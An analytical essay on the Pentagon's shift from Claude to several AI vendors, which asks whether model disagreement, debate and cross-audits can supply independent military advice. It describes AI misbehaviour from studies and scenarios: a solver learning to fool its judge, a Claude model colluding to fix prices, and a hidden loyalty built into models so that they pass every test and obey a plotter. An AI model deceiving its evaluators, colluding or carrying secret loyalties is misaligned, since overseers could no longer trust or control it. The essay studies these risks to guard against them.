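Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Claude to other models, and that he expected to finish that month. Work on Maven had moved months earlier. He said troops using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He also said it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", whether or not there had been a dispute with Anthropic.

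He cited performance as the reason. The best model changes from month to month, and a military tied to one company could be stuck with a model that had fallen behind. His March memorandum had instead cited supply, because he feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Both are good reasons to have several suppliers. Having several also lets the department punish a vendor with less harm to itself. In March it still needed months to replace Claude, and the day after the formal designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

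A policy could satisfy both reasons, performance and supply, without helping civilians get honest and independent advice. To protect performance and supply, the department needs to be able to move everyone quickly to whichever model is best. If it does this well, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force will all use the same model at any given time, and their errors will be about as similar as if the department had only one supplier. The same would happen if users were free to choose but all came to prefer one model for targeting and another for budgets, because the services would still use the same model for any given question.

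Independent advice requires different models to work on the same question at the same time, and civilians have to see where the results differ. This is slower and more expensive, and at least one service will use a model that is not the best available. If the best model misses 20 per cent of flaws and the second-best misses 25, two services using them would both miss only 5 per cent if the models' errors were independent, compared with 20 per cent if both services used the best model and made identical mistakes. The actual gain would be smaller, because models from different companies share some mistakes.

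Even so, the Pentagon's move to several vendors is probably an improvement. It makes possible a second opinion, which was unavailable when Claude was the only model on the classified networks.

### Several models on one platform

Many of the new models reach commanders through Palantir's Maven. Palantir is an integrator, a company that connects other companies' models to the military's data and to the screens officers use. An integrator's software can control which records a model receives, how its instructions are worded, which tools it can use and how its answer appears. If the Army uses ChatGPT and the Navy uses Grok, but Maven gives both models the same incomplete records, their answers are likely to have the same gaps.

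If the platform leaves out a record, adding more models cannot make up for it, just as adding rival services could not make up for a record that a shared network had lost. Tieman and Markou make the related argument that anyone who wants to know how different two AI agents are should compare their whole setup, including instructions, memory and tools, and not just their models.

The integrator is also an agent with its own interests, and may be harder to replace than the companies whose models it carries. Maven's users changed models quickly, which suggests that a model vendor on a good platform is easy to swap. Replacing the platform would mean rebuilding its connections to the data and retraining everyone who uses it. The Pentagon could therefore end its dependence on one model company but become more dependent on one integrator.

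But a shared platform could also make disagreement easier to see. It could send the same question to three models and show a commander, or a congressional investigator, where the answers differ. It could let each service choose its own records and write its own instructions. The Pentagon can largely decide whether Maven works this way, because it can write such requirements into the contract. Michael's reasons for wanting several models, however, would not lead anyone to ask for these requirements.

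### Can the department check what it buys?

The lawsuits produced an unusually detailed public account of how the Pentagon tests a model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic hands over a finished model and then cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. Before each new version goes into use, the department and outside cloud companies test it without Anthropic's supervision. They use prompts that resemble real work and compare the results with earlier models and with human answers.

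This deals fairly well with the fear that a vendor could switch off its model during a battle. Michael made that claim in a court declaration on 17 March, but his second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates. That risk is more serious, because the department wants each new version and the vendor trains it. The Washington majority wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Training can also cause unintended problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice.

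Testing finds common faults more easily than rare ones. If a fault appears in one prompt in 1,000, a test with 1,000 suitable prompts will miss it 37 per cent of the time. With 3,000 prompts, that chance falls to 5 per cent. But more prompts of the same kind will not reveal a fault that appears only in circumstances the testers never thought to include. A loyalty that somebody had hidden in the model would be harder still to find. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that two of the appeals judges raised the opacity of Claude. Every vendor's models are opaque, so replacing Anthropic did not reduce that problem.

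The department could at least measure how often its models fail together. It could take 200 past weapons programmes with known flaws and have two models review the evidence available at the time. If each model missed 40 of the flaws and both missed the same 24, the joint rate would be 12 per cent and r would be 0.5. If they shared only eight misses, r would be zero. Running the same test on complete staff teams, with their own data and officers, would come closer to measuring how independent the services' advice is.

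The cases would have to be absent from the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the forecasting questions because their answers had probably leaked into that data, and the failures of famous weapons are at least as well known as those answers. The best material would be old, unpublished test reports. Most of these belong to the services, which have little reason to volunteer records of their own mistakes, so the secretary's office would probably have to use its new right to demand them.

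## Whether rivalry can be rebuilt among AI systems

A secretary who could measure how often two models fail together could also look for ways to make them fail differently, and so recover some of the benefits of interservice rivalry. The secretary might give each service a model from a different vendor, have separate models audit one another, assign models to argue opposite sides of a decision, or protect officers and AI systems that dissent. No published study seems to have tested these designs in a real military, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other tasks.

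| Design | Information it uses | What it rewards | Who judges | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different vendor for each service | Each service's own records | Winning money and missions | The secretary and Congress | The models share errors, or every service moves to the best one |
| Models auditing one another | The other model's answers, and its training data if the vendor allows | Finding faults | A civilian office | The auditor misses what the office would also miss |
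| Models arguing opposite sides | One shared file of evidence | Persuading the judge | A civilian official | Rhetoric beats evidence |
| Protected dissent | What the dissenter has seen | Very little, beyond safety from punishment | Whoever receives the objection | The dissenter gives way, or a superior buries the objection |

### Whether different models give different advice

Giving each service its own vendor keeps the services' real stakes, but it adds something only if the models differ on military questions.

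The most direct study of this is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. They wrote 400 dilemmas for unnamed states, filled in the names of real ones to make 66,473 questions, and put them to seven models. Alibaba's Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta recommended force significantly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models did not differ significantly on intervention, cooperation or alliances.

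Models from different vendors did not always give different advice. Claude, the larger Llama and a model from the French company Mistral were about equally ready to escalate, while the two Llamas differed widely. The models also shared a bias, often recommending less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A secretary who compared their answers would not notice a bias they all shared.

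In a later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear dilemmas. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and compared all 28 pairs of models. Twenty-seven pairs differed significantly on how far to escalate a crisis, ten on arms control, five on how to stop another state's nuclear programme, and none on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. A secretary could therefore expect a second model to give different advice on a crisis, but not on whether to build the bomb.

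Disagreement between models is not necessarily useful. The benchmark has no correct answers, so two models can differ because one recommends too much risk and the other too little, even if neither identifies anything the other missed. Some of the disagreement is also random. All five runs of a model matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. If each run has an 85 per cent chance of giving the model's usual answer, all five will match about 44 per cent of the time, and two runs of the same model will differ at least a quarter of the time. Two services could easily mistake this random variation for professional disagreement.

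The results also change quickly. In the spring of 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* described a nuclear study by the same team in which the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to favour states acquiring them. In the paper released that August, no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its escalation answers, and no pair differed on acquiring weapons. A ministry that had used the earlier figures to choose a varied set of vendors might have had to choose again within months.

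Newer models seem to reason about war in much the same way. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the models. When he added a sentence telling the models that he was testing them for alignment with human values, all 20 became less willing to start a war, and the average rating fell from about 21 to 7. An integrator such as Palantir could shift every service's advice at once by putting a sentence like that in the shared instructions.

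Models can also have distinct styles and still overlook the same option. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it escalated sharply when time was short and won 75 per cent of those games. An official who thought of it as the cautious adviser would have been badly wrong in an emergency. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender. President Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by privately promising to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a concession that three services using models from three vendors might all have failed to suggest.

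*WARBENCH* (2026) found another weakness shared by the nine models it tested. When one side was far stronger than the other, the models often abandoned military doctrine and recommended either premature retreats or attacks that could not work. This is a serious weakness for all of them to share, because badly outmatched forces most need an unusual idea.

### Debate before a civilian judge

If models do not disagree usefully on their own, civilians can order them to argue opposing sides. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other while a person decides which has given the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that people could judge questions they could not answer alone.

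"AI Safety via Debate" supports the idea of having AI systems argue before a judge with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can make only quick checks can use one expert's help to settle questions whose answers come with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle a much larger class of questions, including which player can force a win in some complicated games. In the paper's first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing programs chose the six pixels it saw.

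In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models read a science-fiction story and debate a question about it, each defending a different answer. The judges could not read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent with no help and 78 per cent when they questioned a single model that might be defending the wrong answer. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, whereas a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate.

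This is encouraging for a secretary, who also depends on people who have read what he has not. But the genuine quotations probably explain much of the result. In a newer experiment the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and the results were much weaker. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose scientific topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and recruited participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from one adviser did not help.

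People who had read a debate still chose the wrong one of two answers more than four times in ten. They had some idea of when they were right, since judgments made with at least 85 per cent confidence were correct three-quarters of the time, but little more than a quarter of judgments were that confident. Groups raised their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when they combined their members' votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

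Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also never let both sides use tricks in the same debate, though two services' debaters presumably would.

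An official short of time might let a model judge instead. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent and hardly changed that of most other models. The best use of debate in a defence ministry would therefore resemble Khan and colleagues' experiment, with the secretary's staff as judges, real test reports for the debaters to quote, and software to check the quotations.

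### Whether an assigned brief can replace a stake

A military service argues against a rival's bomber because it fears losing a mission, while an AI model does so because somebody told it to. Dewatripont and Tirole's "Advocates" suggests that this difference need not matter, provided the advocate is rewarded for finding strong evidence. Training can provide that kind of reward.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge. When the solver worked alone, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to play a critic too. If the solver won a share *r* of the judge's votes, the critic earned 1 − *r*, so one could gain only at the other's expense. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's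 best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 when it worked alone. With training against the actual answers, it was 77.3 per cent.

So a model with no mission to lose can acquire an incentive that works somewhat like a mission, but it is an incentive to win. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to impose a limit of 150 words or fewer, which they acknowledge can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault. The services' quarrels have a similar defect, but admirals who exaggerate to Congress may be believed less the next time they testify. A model that starts each debate afresh doesn't face that risk unless somebody keeps a record of its past debates.

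Assigning an AI model to criticise a plan is a worse substitute for rivalry when nobody has yet asked the right question. In 1949 the Navy criticised the B-36 bomber without being asked, and it could draw on its own jet fighters and pilots. A model assigned to criticise a plan works only on the plan and information it is given. Civilians would have to choose the plans and pay for independent tests themselves.

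Ordering a critic to object also makes its objections less informative. Suppose one weapons programme in four has a serious flaw. A critic under such orders will object to every programme, so the mere fact of an objection leaves the chance of a flaw at 25 per cent. If the critic is free to approve, and objects to 80 per cent of flawed programmes and 20 per cent of sound ones, an objection raises that chance to 57 per cent.

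A model may also have a bias that nobody chose. A secretary knows that the Navy likes ships and can discount its advice, but there may be nobody who knows how training has biased a model. Payne's models made no concessions, though he does not suggest that anyone wanted them to behave that way. AI overseers could also cooperate with the systems they are meant to check. ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest* mentions a Claude model that colluded with its rivals to fix prices in a business simulation.

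### When one model can check another

An auditing model can be allowed to approve what it examines. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, where the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

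The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the judge checked much less after receiving criticism and treated the criticism as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an audit may add little if a defence ministry's civilian office reads only the auditor's conclusion. The office would also need the failed test or faulty calculation, and somebody able to reproduce it.

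Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough, and audits would then need fairly little computation. The critic's mistakes would still matter. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models like themselves, which is a good reason to choose an auditor whose errors differ from those of the model it checks.

Auditing is harder when someone has designed the model to pass. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In its scenario, a company's chief executive has replaced most researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which passes it on to later ones. The company eventually sells the army a model that passes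 every test but obeys the executive in a crisis.

This would require AI much more capable than the models of 2025, and a military that could use force without many soldiers. Forethought recommends that independent auditors examine a model's internal workings, training data and code, because its answers alone might reveal nothing. However, the auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit. Two vendors auditing each other would be more evenly matched, and each would want the other to lose its contract, giving it a stake something like that of a rival service. But each would have to show its most valuable secrets to a competitor, so the government would probably have to hire a third party or do the audits itself.

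### Several suppliers as protection against a coup

Forethought wants governments to develop military AI with systems from several independent providers, so that one hidden loyalty cannot spread through the whole force. The Pentagon instead cited performance and supply as its reasons for having several vendors. Protection from a coup requires the models to control different weapons, whereas for better advice several of them must study the same question.

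Suppose each vendor has an independent 2 per cent chance of supplying a secretly loyal model. If one vendor supplies the whole force, the chance that all of it answers to a plotter is 2 per cent. If three vendors each supply a part, that chance falls below one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one part answers to a plotter rises to nearly 6 per cent. Forethought notes that plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as they could keep other forces from intervening. Using several vendors therefore protects against a plot only if the loyal parts of the force can stop the disloyal one.

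The military also has to divide its use among the vendors in practice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military has several AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. Plotters break into that system and have it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. A department that quickly moves all its users to the best available model would be vulnerable to this attack, however many contracts it had signed.

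Governments have long used a similar method, called counterbalancing, with human forces. They keep separate armed bodies, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, so that none can seize power alone. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied counterbalancing using data from many countries and 16 case studies. Her article *Preventing Coups d'état* finds that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent, and that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), which summarises her later book, she explains that soldiers may resent the new force, and that a coup attempt is more likely to grow into a civil war when there are several forces to fight it.

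The evidence that new forces provoke coups is uncertain. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* points out that leaders may create new forces because they already expect trouble, and that De Bruin acknowledges she cannot rule this out. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had also been unimpressed by counterbalancing, based on his own work.

Measures that protect a government from coups can also make its army more likely to lose battles. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Leaders who feared their own officers promoted them for loyalty, restricted realistic training, centralised command and discouraged units from communicating with one another. These practices made their armies fight worse. Iraq's army improved late in its war with Iran, after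 Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these controls.

Using several AI vendors need not involve any of those practices, but a government that feared a plot might well stop the vendors' systems from communicating. Its drones and ships could then struggle to reach each other, as soldiers in Grenada struggled to reach the Navy by radio. An established democracy with little risk of a coup would weaken its forces considerably for protection it hardly needs, at least while people still do most of the fighting. It could instead keep common data formats and a common channel for orders, and use separate models for analysis, where a disagreement would cause a few days' delay rather than a lost battle.

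Separate analysis also costs money, though it seems worth the money for large programmes. Suppose again that one programme in four has a serious flaw and that the first service's staff misses 20 per cent of flaws. If a second model catches 40 per cent of the flaws they missed, it prevents a mistake in 2 per cent of programmes (0.25 × 0.2 × 0.4). If the mistake would waste $10 billion on a weapon, the second model's analysis is worth $200 million on average. For a $10 million office tool, it is worth only $200,000, and an extra round of testing could easily cost more than that.

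### Refusal and dissent

De Bruin finds that counterbalancing defeats coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making the forces harder to coordinate. This is a problem for anyone hoping to copy it with machines. Drones from three vendors might sit idle while drones from a fourth surrounded the parliament, unless someone had designed the idle drones to intervene or given people a way to order them to.

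Forethought therefore wants military AI to obey the law and sometimes to refuse an order even when a leader insists it is legal. Militaries understandably object that a system that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one by mistake, perhaps in mid-battle. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about who should decide such limits. Forethought also suggests sending orders through several officials, or requiring several senior ones to approve them, which leaves more of the judgment to people.

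Dissent over advice carries less risk, because civilians can still reject the advice. But AI systems that confer may soon stop disagreeing. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel after giving some of them a false belief about the topic. When the panel had to reach a consensus, copies in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those in the majority. Even when consensus was not required, minority copies given the true belief abandoned right answers more often than minority copies given the false belief adopted them.

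After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in seven-member panels that mixed several vendors' models, but fell slightly in panels of seven identical models. Forced agreement made the models' answers worse, much as the search for a joint position weakened the service chiefs' advice. A secretary would do better to collect each model's answer before the models see one another's, and to keep a record of any minority answer.

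Vendors could also make their models agree without discussing it. If the Pentagon scored every model by how often officers accepted its drafts, each vendor would have reason to train its model to suit the same officers' tastes. Scoring models partly on faults that later proved real would weaken that pressure, though those scores could take years to arrive.

A model has no career to protect, but staff officers can easily discard its objections. On 57 per cent of the escalation prompts in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear study, five tries produced at least two different answers. An officer who disliked a model's warning could often ask again and send the secretary the more agreeable answer. The simplest protection is to save every run somewhere the officer's superiors cannot delete it.

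Such a record would also help human dissenters, who need evidence as well as protection. A captain who suspected that headquarters had kept asking until the model approved its plan could show a congressional committee the earlier answers. The committee would still need the captain, or someone like him, to identify the relevant files among several thousand.
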